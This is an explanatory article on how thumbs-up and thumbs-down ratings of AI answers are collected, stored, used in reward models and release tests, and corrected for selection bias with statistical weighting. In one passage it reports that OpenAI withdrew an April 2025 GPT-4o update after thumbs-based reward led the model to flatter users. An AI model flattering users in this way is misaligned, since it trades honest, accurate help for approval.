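# Thumbs ratings on AI-generated answers: their use in training and monitoring, and their biases

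## What thumbs ratings are and where they enter an AI answer system

A thumbs rating is a press of the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an AI-generated answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have these buttons, and so do AI search systems, which retrieve web pages and use a large language model (a program that has learned to write from huge amounts of text) to compose an answer from them. The best-known AI search feature is probably Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary links. More than a billion people used them by March 2025, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). Companies use ratings to train models, find failures in a running product, and decide whether a new version should replace the old one.

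A single thumbs rating records only that someone approved or disapproved of something. How much a company can learn from it depends on how the rated answer was produced.

### From a question to a rated answer

Google's guide for website owners gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. A traditional search engine would look for matching pages and list them. An AI search system takes several more steps before showing the user an answer. *NExT-Search* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes them roughly as follows.

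The system begins by splitting the question into narrower searches, a step Google calls "query fan-out". For the lawn, these might be a search for the best herbicides, one for ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and one for preventing weeds. For each search, the system retrieves and ranks material from its index of the web, usually passages rather than whole pages. The language model receives the best passages along with the question and writes a single answer, often with links to its sources. Engineers call this combination of retrieval and writing "retrieval-augmented generation". The answer then appears on the screen with the rating buttons below it. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, a user who presses thumbs-down can also pick a category of problem and type an explanation, and the submission includes the latest query and its search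 results.

Now suppose the answer about the lawn is wrong because it recommends a weedkiller that kills the grass too. The user knows enough about gardening to notice and presses thumbs-down without leaving a comment.

A thumbs-down on the herbicide answer doesn't show which stage of the system failed. The search may have been too broad and returned advice on clearing driveways. The search may have been fine, but the ranking put a bad page on top. Or the top page may have listed one product for lawns and another for gravel paths, and the language model mixed them up. Dai and colleagues consider this the main loss for search companies in moving from links to answers, and they propose letting users inspect and correct the separate stages. An engineer could often work out the cause, but only by reading the full logs.

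### What web search learned from clicks

On a page of ten links, each click belongs to one result. Google records which link a user clicks, how long the user hovers over a link, and whether and how quickly the user returns from the page, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted in its remedies ruling in the antitrust case against the company. Users don't have to press a feedback button to generate these records, which a Google system called Navboost collects for web results in what one witness called "just a giant table".

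Clicks need careful interpretation, though, because they may reflect a result's position as well as its quality. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising they looked. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the top one far more, which its quality only partly explains. When the judges preferred the second result and a student clicked just one of the two, five of seven clicks still went to the top one. Those numbers are small, but students still favoured the top result when the researchers secretly swapped the two (10 of 17 clicks).

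A click works much better as a comparison between results than as an endorsement of one. Someone who skips the second result and clicks the third has probably seen both and chosen between them. When Joachims and colleagues turned clicks into comparisons of this kind, the comparisons matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

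There remains the problem of results that nobody clicks. They may be useless, or users may never have scrolled down that far. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, deal with this by weighting. In their simplest model, a user clicks a result only after looking at it and finding it relevant:

P(click at rank k) = p_k × r

Here p_k is the probability that a user looks at rank k, and r is 1 for a relevant result and 0 for an irrelevant one. If the company counts each click at rank k as 1/p_k clicks, a relevant result gets an expected total of p_k × 1/p_k = 1 per search, whatever its rank. For example, if one user in five looks at rank eight, each click there counts five times. The company can estimate the p_k with a small experiment that moves random results to the top.

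Weighting thumbs ratings in the same way, by the inverse of the chance that the user would rate at all, requires that chance to depend only on things the company can observe, like rank. But whether people press a thumb presumably depends in part on how they felt about the answer, so the rated answers differ from the unrated ones in ways that are hard to correct (selection bias). A single answer also has no skipped neighbour to compare it with.

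### Signals other than the thumb

Search companies can still learn from behaviour. A click, a rephrased question or a return visit is an implicit signal: the company treats it as a sign of how satisfied the user is, although the user did not mean it as feedback. In chatbots, users express some of these signals in words. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses a 2024 list by Don-Yehiya and colleagues: users praise the answer, rephrase their request, point out an error with or without correcting it, or ask for clarification. The terms aren't settled, and some researchers call even a heart or a thumb "implicit".

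Users rarely give explicit feedback, so implicit signals are attractive. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 paid online workers as they read chatbot answers. Adding these signals to a model that predicted the workers' preferences from the text alone raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%.

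AI overviews have also made older behavioral signals harder to interpret. Search engineers have long treated more than 30 seconds on a clicked page as a sign that the user found something useful there. When an AI overview appears above the results, the same 30 seconds may mean that the overview failed and the user had to look elsewhere, or that it was good enough to make the user curious about a related topic. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well behavior predicts satisfaction in 6,589 logged searches where users had scored the overview from one to five. A fixed rule based on time spent had a correlation of 0.29 with those scores, where 1 would be a perfect match, and a rule based on clicks and rephrased searches had a correlation of 0.18. The paper's own method, in which a language model interprets each action in light of the question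 and the overview, reached 0.46.

### How a model learns from people's judgements

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns from large amounts of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then shapes how it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model is first fine-tuned to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely.

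Something has to supply the scores. People can't read every answer a model writes during training, so companies train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge an answer. The usual raw material is comparisons by annotators, people whom a company pays to judge answers under written guidelines. An annotator sees two answers to the same question, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score s, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

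P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices more likely under these predictions.

A thumbs rating applies to a single answer rather than a pair, so a reward model trained on thumbs directly estimates how likely an answer to a given question is to get a thumbs-up. Meta has built both kinds of reward model for its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one on annotators' pairs and another on whether users had put a heart on an answer, and used both alongside a third for safety.

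Single ratings reflect the question as well as the answer. When two answers to the same question are compared, the Bradley–Terry formula cancels out anything that depends only on the question, so adding three points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. Han and colleagues noticed that hearts clustered in chats about companionship, in recommendations and in personal writing, and that users often gave them as a friendly way to end a conversation. A model trained on such data can predict hearts fairly well from the type of conversation, even if it isn't much good at telling a better answer from a worse one. AI search probably has a similar problem, since a question about holiday beaches is more likely to put people in a generous mood than one about tax penalties.

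Human judgement is only one source of reward. OpenAI combines several signals, including correctness and safety, and their relative weights shape the resulting model. Google describes a reward for AI Mode, its more conversational search feature, that favors statements likely to be accurate and supported by the retrieved material.

### A user's thumb and an annotator's choice

The argument for using ratings from users is that they know what they wanted. An annotator who reads the question about the lawn has to guess whether the person owns a dog, hates chemicals or needs the garden ready for a party on Saturday. Joachims and colleagues make the same point about experts who grade search results, who have to imagine what everyone who typed the same words wanted, while each user acts on their own need. Han and colleagues add that annotators apply priorities that researchers wrote for them, which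 ordinary users may not share.

Annotators, however, work under much better conditions for judging. They see two answers side by side, and people tend to compare things more reliably than they grade them one at a time. They can also check the guidelines for whether a mostly correct answer that leaves out a safety warning deserves a thumbs-up, while users each apply their own standard. Users also choose which answers to rate, and a few rate in bad faith, whereas annotators judge whatever the company assigns.

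Timing may matter most in search. Users who rate an answer at all do so in the middle of another task, often before they know whether the answer was good. For example, a recommended weedkiller may take days to kill the grass. An annotator may not know much about herbicides either, but a company can pay for the ten minutes it takes to look them up.

Ratings still have some value. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is plausible because people seldom bother to complain about a good answer. Problems arise when developers use that signal to decide on a particular change to the system.

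### One thumbs-down, three uses

If the gardener's thumbs-down is used in training, it becomes one record among millions, containing the question, the answer and a "bad" label. If enough similar records accumulate, the reward model gives such answers lower scores, and reinforcement learning makes the language model less likely to write them. This is fine if the language model was at fault, but if the mistake came from a badly ranked page, training adjusts the language model instead of the ranking, and the model may just learn to give vague answers about weedkillers.

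The best public evidence for this use comes from chatbots, including Meta's hearts. OpenAI also added thumbs data to the reward for an April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users. There is less evidence for AI search. Google says it uses people's feedback to develop and improve generative AI in Search, but doesn't say how. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia learned that Google trains a model behind AI Overviews on "Search data", but not what kind or how much. It called the evidence that user-interaction data trains Google's Gemini models "sparse".

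In monitoring, the same press adds one to a count. Suppose the share of thumbs-down among ratings on gardening questions climbs over a week. An engineer opens some of the rated answers, sees the weedkiller and traces it to its source page. A single rating can be very useful here because it comes with the query and results, and a person reads them. Google says it looks for solutions that improve a broad range of similar searches, so the fix might change how the system ranks pages about herbicides in general.

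Release decisions use the least of the information in a rating. Before launching a new model, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which assigns people to versions at random, and looks at totals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. The gardener's thumbs-down would count against whichever version the gardener was assigned. The company would see a small difference between two percentages, which doesn't show that the rating concerned weedkiller.

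The gardener noticed the mistake, but someone who knew less about lawns could have liked the same answer for its clarity and pressed thumbs-up before trying the advice. The training data would then include advice that kills grass as an example of a good answer, and in the A/B test the two ratings would cancel out.

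## Collecting ratings

Designers decide where to put the thumbs buttons, whether to ask users for a reason, and what the company saves with each rating. These choices partly determine whether a user's complaint reaches an engineer in a usable form.

There is little research on these choices. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the shopping site eBay, is probably the most detailed study so far. The researchers began with 40 products that had generative AI features. They set aside eight that had no dedicated way to give feedback and catalogued the other 32, which included ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, by details such as the button's symbol, the wording around it and the options on the form. Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each scored three feedback tools against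 11 criteria, such as how easy the button was to find, so each of the 12 tools under review had about six scorers. Finally, the researchers built a prototype and watched 13 eBay users try it in one-hour video interviews. Each user imagined a problem, such as an offensive or inaccurate answer, and talked aloud while trying to report it.

This is a good way to find out what confuses people, but it can't show how much a given design changes the rating rate (the share of all answers that get any rating). The interviewers had told the 13 users to report something, so the tests left out the decision that matters most in practice, which is whether to give feedback at all. The users were 36 to 70 years old and all from the United States. eBay funded the work and employs two of the researchers, though the other two ran the user tests. Companies presumably have much better numbers from their own experiments,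 but they don't seem to publish them.

### The button

In a study by Frik and colleagues, all 13 users noticed the thumbs when they sat below the AI output, though some didn't fully understand what they were for. Users took longer to make sense of thumbs above the output, because they read the screen from top to bottom. Some didn't notice thumbs laid over an image. The researchers also found products where people had to hover over the answer, hold a finger on it or open a menu before any button appeared.

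Google puts thumbs buttons at the bottom of each AI overview and also takes feedback through a three-dot menu at the top right. Frik and colleagues also recommend the bottom, but they warn that a company may get fewer responses if people don't scroll that far. In search, this probably loses more ratings from people who stop reading early, whether they found the answer in the first sentence or gave up in the second paragraph. A new model that writes longer answers could also get fewer ratings simply because the buttons are further down.

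The users mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives. One complained that a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". A plain text link was easier to miss and didn't allow a quick vote. When a flag appeared next to the thumbs, people weren't sure how it differed from a thumbs-down.

A drawback of thumbs is that they look like a vote. When users imagined encountering harmful content or a technical fault, some looked for a "report" link or customer support instead of using the thumbs, and some wanted to tell the chatbot directly. Frik and colleagues recommend a separate "Report a problem" option. If a company adds one, some of its worst failures will be missing from the thumbs data.

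People also disagreed about what they were rating. Even when the screen showed a single generated item, some users thought the thumbs were for that item and others thought they were for the whole feature. The disagreement was wider for a feature that returned both text and product listings, which is the closest thing in the study to AI search. A thumbs-down on an AI overview might mean that the text is wrong, that the links are poor, or that the person didn't want an overview at all. Google says people can't turn overviews off, although they can filter a results page to show only web links, so I expect some thumbs-downs to be protests against the feature itself.

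Google's labels, "Good overview" and "Bad overview", name what users are rating. Separate thumbs for the text and the links would be more specific, and feedback on components may also be better for training. But the eBay employees worried that several sets of thumbs would confuse people, and Frik and colleagues expect users to sometimes rate the wrong part even then.

Wording can also change the standard people apply. Frik and colleagues advise against labels such as "Helpful" and "Not helpful" because they may lead users to think about usefulness and forget about problems such as bias. Google's instructions, which have a mild version of this problem, tell people to choose "Good overview" if they found the overview helpful and "Bad overview" if they found it unhelpful, inaccurate, biased or otherwise problematic. An answer can be both helpful and biased, and the instructions don't make clear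 which button to choose in that case.

### Reasons and comments

After a user rates an answer, many products offer a short list of preset reasons. The software stores the chosen reason as a code, so the company can count complaints by type without reading them. Google Cloud's documentation site uses such lists, although for help pages rather than AI answers. A reader who presses thumbs-down can choose "Hard to understand", "Incorrect information or sample code", "Missing the information/samples I need" or "Other". After thumbs-up, the choices are "Easy to understand", "Solved my problem" and "Other".

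To choose a reason code, users have to diagnose what is wrong with an answer, and they may not be able to. Even the eBay employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". In AI search, an irrelevant answer often results from a bad search, while an inaccurate one often results from a bad source or a misreading of a good one. If users treat the two labels as synonyms, engineers who rely on the counts will look for the problem in the wrong part of the system.

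Frik and colleagues also found worse labels, such as "overactive refusal" and "being lazy", which mean little to people who don't build language models. In the user tests, people mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger rather than harassment or bullying. Several people also doubted that they could recognise a copyright or privacy violation, so the researchers suggest putting "potential" in front of that option.

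A missing option is harder to notice from the data. Every list of preset reasons in the survey covered output quality, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content. If a product has no option for bias, a count of zero bias complaints gives no information about how biased its answers are.

In the prototype, most users either weren't sure they could select more than one reason or wrongly assumed they couldn't. The gardener might choose "inaccurate" and leave out "harmful", and the company wouldn't learn that the answer had both problems. Frik and colleagues recommend six to eight options, with "Other" at the end and an instruction to choose all that apply.

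Free text can supply what the codes leave out, such as which weedkiller killed the grass. But some users thought a box labelled "Do you have any other feedback?" was only for problems missing from the list, and some took a box two or three lines tall as a sign that the company wanted a short answer.

The researchers want explanations to be optional, because someone who believes they are compulsory may close the form without sending the thumb. I think that is right, but it divides raters into those who only press a thumb and those who also explain why. The reason codes come only from the second group, which probably has a higher share of experts and very annoyed people.

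### What the record has to contain

Google's developer site, AI Studio, shows what a fairly full record looks like. According to Google's *Feedback*, the company stores the prompts and responses, any uploaded files, the rating, the chosen categories, written comments, the model that produced the response, and its settings. An AI search system also needs to save what it retrieved. For the lawn question, a useful record would contain the following:

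- The question. A paragraph recommending a weedkiller for gravel paths is a good answer to one question and a terrible answer to another. An engineer who sees only the paragraph can't tell which it was.
- The retrieved pages, in their ranked order and as they read at the time. Without them, nobody can distinguish a bad source from a good source that the model misread. A list of links isn't enough, since a site may have corrected its advice by the time someone investigates.
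- The exact answer. A language model may write something different when an engineer enters the same question again, so it may be impossible to recreate the mistake.
- The model version, and ideally the version of the search system as well. If this is missing, a team can't tell whether a complaint concerns a fault it has already fixed, or which release caused a rise in complaints.
- The position in the conversation, with the earlier turns. A thumbs-down on the fifth answer could be about that answer or about the four before it. A thumbs-up on the last one may be a way of saying goodbye.
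- The reason code. Without one, the company knows that something went wrong but can't count how often each type of failure occurs unless people (or another model) read the answers.

Actual records often contain less. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs, Microsoft collects only the thumb until the user presses Submit on a second form. If the user closes that form, the rating adds to a count but gives engineers nothing they can act on. Pressing Submit adds the prompt and the response, including any citations shown. With the user's agreement, Microsoft can also collect the chat history, the files Copilot drew on, the full prompt sent to the language model, and log files. Microsoft notes that the files may include content the answer never cited, and that the logs may be the only way to find out why Copilot answered as it did. The ratings that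 are easiest to diagnose therefore come from users who submit the form and agree to share this additional data.

Feedback on Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode includes the most recent query and its search results, according to Google. But people can ask follow-up questions in AI Mode, and these may make no sense alone. Google gives the example of someone who compares cats and dogs and then asks "Which one lives longer?" Google doesn't say whether it also attaches the earlier turns, the narrower searches the system ran, or the model version to the feedback. It may well keep these in other logs and match them up later.

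Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, stores the whole conversation with each rating but leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. If Claude misreads a file from a user's Drive and the user presses thumbs-down, the record includes the mistake but not the file's contents, unless the user had pasted them into the chat.

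### What users agree to when they press a thumb

The more complete the record, the more a rating reveals about the person who gave it. Many users have told their chatbot provider not to train on their conversations, but several companies make an exception for conversations the user rates.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if someone who has opted out of training rates an answer in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. For business products, OpenAI doesn't train on conversations by default. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down in its Playground, where developers try out models, brings up an offer to share the feedback along with the conversation up to that point.

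Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists material that users provide through the thumbs as a ground for training, separate from the user's general permission. This ground also applies to business customers, whose conversations Anthropic otherwise leaves out of training by default. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes an ordinary chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it, but keeps data submitted with a rating for five years.

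Google collects the most context with feedback in its Gemini chatbot app. Turning off the app's Keep Activity setting stops Google from using future chats to improve its AI models. But if users then submit feedback, it includes the last 24 hours of their chats and any files in them, according to the August 2026 Q&A accompanying Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Someone who rates a recipe in the evening may therefore also send Google a question they asked about a rash that morning.

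Microsoft and Perplexity are less clear about whether opting out of training covers rated answers. Microsoft's models can learn from aggregated thumbs ratings, according to its *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024). Users of consumer Copilot can opt out of training, but where Microsoft explains that choice, it doesn't say whether rated answers are an exception. Perplexity, an AI search company, uses both searches and feedback reports to improve its product, according to Gomez's *What data does Perplexity collect about me?* For users who object, she points to a setting that she describes as covering "search data". It is on by default for individual users, and turning it off affects only data that Perplexity collects afterwards.

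The table gives the position in the companies' help and privacy articles. "Not stated" means that these articles don't settle the matter for ratings.

| Product | Training on a rated chat after an opt-out | Human review | How long the company keeps ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | Not stated | Yes, with the data disconnected from accounts | Not stated |
| Google Gemini app | Yes, including the last 24 hours of chats | Yes, by trained teams | Up to 3 years |
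| Microsoft Copilot (consumer) | Not stated | Some conversations, with no opt-out | Not stated (18 months by default for conversations) |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Not stated (feedback used "only to improve Copilot") | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI ChatGPT | Yes, the entire conversation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic Claude | Yes, the entire conversation | Not stated | Up to 5 years |
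| Perplexity | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The two dedicated AI search products, Google's and Perplexity's, are among the least specific. None of the companies says in these articles what share of answers users rate or how much weight ratings have in training.

These terms could affect who rates. People who know that rating an answer sends the whole conversation to the company have a good reason not to rate one about debt or depression, so a company might get fewer ratings on exactly the topics where mistakes do the most damage. The evidence for this is weak. Most of the users Frik and colleagues interviewed didn't mind when they read the privacy notice, and some said they would normally skip it, but they were thinking about shopping, where there is less to hide. In some products the notice appeared only after the user's rating had gone through.

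Employers have a more certain effect on who rates answers. Administrators can remove the thumbs from Microsoft 365 Copilot for a whole organisation, and Anthropic says owners of Claude business accounts can do the same. If a large law firm did this, the data could lose thousands of potential raters, most of whom ask about law.

### How Google's search team says it uses thumbs

Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, said in a CNN podcast that his team looks at thumbs ratings and problem reports "religiously" and takes every one seriously (transcribed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences*, 2026). He added that Google has systems that process user feedback at scale.

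Google's systems must process most of the ratings. If one in a thousand of the billion-plus people who use AI Overviews submitted one rating a month, Google would receive about a million ratings monthly. Reading them at a minute each would take about 100 people working full time. Software probably groups them and people read a selection, but Stein didn't say how large the selection is or how Google chooses it.

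When the interviewer first asked how Google catches mistakes, Stein talked about running many types of questions through the system and checking the results. He mentioned thumbs ratings only after she asked whether there was a button.

Stein was more cautious in the other interview, reported in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Robby Stein Names 5 SEO Factors For AI Mode*. He described thumbs as one of several signs of quality, together with evaluations by people outside the live product and whether users come back. He said any one of these can mislead. He gave the example that people may search more because the product is failing them, so Google measures repeated attempts to find the same thing and treats a high value as bad. He gave no comparable example of how thumbs mislead.

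### Comparing ratings before and after a redesign

Suppose an AI search system gives 100,000 answers a day and 80,000 of them satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 4% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the company gets 800 of each. The thumbs-up share (the percentage of all ratings that are thumbs-up) is 50%.

Now a designer moves the phone app's thumbs-up button into a menu, and half of the satisfied users who would have pressed it no longer do. The company gets 400 thumbs-up and still 800 thumbs-down, so the thumbs-up share falls to 33%. If the designer had instead added a friendly label that doubled the number of satisfied raters, the share would have risen to 67%. The answers are equally good in all three cases. These numbers are invented, but Frik and colleagues found products that asked for both kinds of feedback on the web and only for complaints on the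 phone. The thumbs-up share for such a product could fall just because more people had started using it on their phones.

Each record should therefore also include the interface version and device type. When a company changes the buttons, it can run an A/B test of the old and new designs for a few weeks while keeping the model the same. Any difference in ratings beyond chance then comes from the design, and the company can use it to estimate roughly how much the change will shift its charts. A correction based on that difference may not last, because a later model could please or annoy different people, and correcting for who rates is hard even when the buttons don't change.

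Reason codes have the same weakness. Frik and colleagues recommend moving the most popular reasons to the top of the list and rewording or removing most of the rarely used ones. This helps users, but people probably choose options near the top more often because they see them first, as they do with search results. A reason that moves up could become more common without any change in the answers. The researchers also propose merging "Stereotyping or bias", "Offensive or inappropriate" and "Harmful or unsafe" into two categories, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". A company that did this in June couldn't tell whether complaints about bias had risen since May without reading the comments.

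## Estimating quality when few users rate

In the redesign example, 80% of the answers satisfied the user. A real company doesn't know that number and has to estimate it from the small share of answers that users rate.

Suppose an AI system gives 100,000 answers, of which 80,000 are good and 20,000 are bad. Users rate 1% of the good answers and 6% of the bad ones, always giving good answers a thumbs-up and bad answers a thumbs-down. The company receives 800 thumbs-up and 1,200 thumbs-down. The thumbs-up share is 40%, half the true share of good answers, even though every rating is correct.

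The 40% is correct for the 2,000 rated answers, but bad answers make up 60% of those and only 20% of all answers. More ratings wouldn't fix this. With 2,000 ratings, chance alone could move the share by about two points either way. A hundred times as much traffic would cut that to 0.2 points, but the share would still describe only the rated answers.

### Missing not at random

Whether a company can ignore the unrated answers depends on why users didn't rate them. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) uses a classification of missing data by the statisticians Little and Rubin that also applies to thumbs ratings.

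Ratings are *missing completely at random* if the chance that a rating is missing doesn't depend on the answer or the user's opinion of it. This would be true if the buttons appeared under a random 2% of answers and everyone who saw them pressed one. Ratings are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on things the company has observed. For example, phone users might rate half as often as desktop users, but on each device, good and bad answers might be equally likely to get a rating. The company could then calculate the thumbs-up share for each device and combine the two in proportion to traffic. Ratings are *missing not at random* if the chance still depends on the user's unrecorded opinion after the company accounts for everything it observed. The search example is of this kind because users are more likely to leave good answers unrated.

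Marlin and colleagues measured how much this can matter on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, where users could rate songs as they played. In 2006 they asked users to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and compared these ratings with those the same 5,400 people had earlier chosen to give. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. Where someone had rated the same song both times, the two ratings mostly agreed, so people hadn't simply become harsher.

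LaunchCast also played people more of the songs they liked, so some of the gap came from what they heard rather than what they chose to rate. But 65% of users said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

Moderate reviews are similarly scarce online. *The polarity of online reviews* covers more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. An earlier version, *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (2019), reports that most reviews are typically at the positive end of the scale, with some at the negative end and a few in the middle. Using experiments and surveys as well as the reviews, the researchers found that people with extreme opinions are more likely to post a review.

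The shape alone wouldn't prove this, because the customers' experiences might really have been extreme. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, could check because a hotel group gave her guests' private satisfaction scores, including those of guests who never posted a review. She measures over-representation as the chance that one group posts a review divided by the average chance. Among guests the hotels hadn't asked for a review, those who scored their stay 4 out of 10 or lower were 5% of the total but 10% of the reviewers, a factor of about 2. In the search example, the factor is 6% / 2% = 3 for bad answers and 1% / 2% = 0.5 for good ones.

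A company can't apply these factors to its own product, because the experiences that prompt people to rate vary between products. Radio listeners were most eager to rate what they loved, while very unhappy hotel guests were the most likely to post a review unprompted. Thumbs ratings also have no middle option, so someone who would have given three stars probably doesn't rate at all.

### Correcting the odds

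If a company somehow knew how much more often users rate bad answers than good ones, the correction would be easy. Let q be the share of answers that are good, g the share of good answers that users rate, and b the share of bad answers that they rate. Out of N answers, the company can expect N × q × g thumbs-up and N × (1 − q) × b thumbs-down. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

q / (1 − q) = (thumbs-up / thumbs-down) × (b / g)

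The left side is the odds that an answer is good. In the example, the ratings give odds of 800 to 1,200, or 2/3. Users rate bad answers six times as often as good ones, so the company multiplies by 6 and gets odds of 4 to 1, which is 80%. If it assumes a ratio of 3, it gets 2 to 1, or 67%. If it reports the thumbs-up share unadjusted, it is in effect assuming a ratio of 1.

The ratio can also change. Suppose that a month later users are tired of complaining and rate only 3% of bad answers. The company receives 600 thumbs-down instead of 1,200, and the thumbs-up share rises to 57% even though quality hasn't changed. Or suppose that quality falls to 70% while the rating rate for bad answers drops to 3.5%. The company then receives 700 thumbs-up and 1,050 thumbs-down, so the share stays at 40% and an alert based on it doesn't trigger.

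The ratings don't reveal which ratio is right. All four of these systems would produce 800 thumbs-up and 1,200 thumbs-down from 100,000 answers:

| Good answers | Share of good answers that users rate | Share of bad answers that users rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 2% | 2% |
| 80% | 1% | 6% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 24% |

Two counts can't determine three unknowns, so the company needs another piece of information. If it assumes only that the ratings are honest, it knows that at least 800 answers were good and at least 1,200 were bad, so the share of good answers could be anywhere from 0.8% to 98.8%.

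### Weighting by the chance of a rating

The correction for clicks on low-ranked links, which counts each click as 1/p_k clicks, has a general form called inverse-propensity weighting. A propensity is the chance that a particular rating appears in the data. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought the method to recommender systems, which suggest things like films and songs. For thumbs it would look like this:

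estimated quality = (1/N) × Σ (y_i / p_i), summed over the rated answers

Here y_i is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and p_i is the propensity of answer i. In the example, each thumbs-up has a propensity of 0.01, so it counts as 100 good answers. The 800 thumbs-up therefore count as 80,000 good answers out of 100,000, which is correct.

The method works only if every answer has some chance of being rated. If a law firm has removed the thumbs buttons from its employees' software, weighting cannot recover their opinions. The propensities must also be correct. If the company gives every answer the average rating rate of 2%, each thumbs-up counts as 50 good answers and the estimate returns to 40%.

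Weighting can make a large difference when the propensities are right. Schnabel and colleagues filled in a complete table of ratings for 1,683 films by 944 users, then hid 95% of it, hiding low ratings much more often than high ones. They used the remaining ratings to estimate the errors in several sets of predictions. One set predicted five stars for some one-star films, and another predicted five stars for an equal number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but the estimates from the visible ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look far better. Weighting recovered the true values almost exactly.

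In that experiment the researchers had set the propensities themselves. A company with thumbs buttons has to estimate them, and Schnabel and colleagues describe two ways to do it. The first predicts whether someone will rate from observable facts, such as the device or the topic, so it works only if ratings are missing at random. The second lets the propensity depend on the opinion, using Bayes' rule:

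P(rated | good) = P(good | rated) × P(rated) / P(good)

The company can measure the first two quantities on the right, which are 0.40 and 0.02 in the example. The third is the overall share of good answers, which the company is trying to estimate, so the weighting just returns whatever value the company assumes for it. Assuming 0.8 gives a propensity of 1% and an estimated quality of 80%, while assuming 0.4 gives 2% and 40%.

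This isn't a flaw in the original use, because Schnabel and colleagues wanted to predict how individual people would rate individual songs. They took the overall distribution from a small random sample. On the Yahoo data, setting aside 5% of the random-song ratings for this purpose let them make better use of over 300,000 ratings of songs that users chose themselves, and the average prediction error fell from 1.15 stars to 0.81. A company that only wants to know its overall quality can estimate it from the random sample alone.

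Weighting also makes estimates noisier. Recommender researchers still struggle with this noise and with finding suitable propensities, according to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025). At Meta, users react to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's answers, so each reaction would count as about 1,000 answers. If two people reacted positively just to say goodbye, they would add about 2,000 "good" answers to the estimate. Schnabel and colleagues point out that it can be better to deliberately overstate very small propensities, which adds some bias but reduces noise.

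Implicit signals have the same problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a copied answer as the result of both the user's liking for it and the user's inclination to copy, which the company can't observe separately. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a line from a friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it. The method trains one model to estimate liking and another to estimate the inclination to copy. The researchers prove that this removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are correct, but they tested it on existing data sets with simulated user behaviour, and the estimates may not be correct for real users.

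### Weighting by topic

A company can also sort its answers into topics and correct for the fact that some topics attract more ratings than others. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification:

estimated quality = Σ (π_c × u_c), summed over topics

Here π_c is topic c's share of all answers, which the company can count without any ratings, and u_c is the share of ratings within the topic that are thumbs-up. The method assumes that within a topic, good and bad answers are equally likely to draw a rating.

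For example, suppose that 75% of the 100,000 answers are about cooking and 90% of those are good, while the other 25% are about tax and only half are good. Overall quality is 80% again. If users rate 1% of cooking answers and 5% of tax answers, regardless of quality, the company gets 1,300 thumbs-up out of 2,000 ratings, or 65%. Thumbs-up make up 90% of cooking ratings and 50% of tax ratings, and weighting these shares by traffic gives 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, which matches the true quality.

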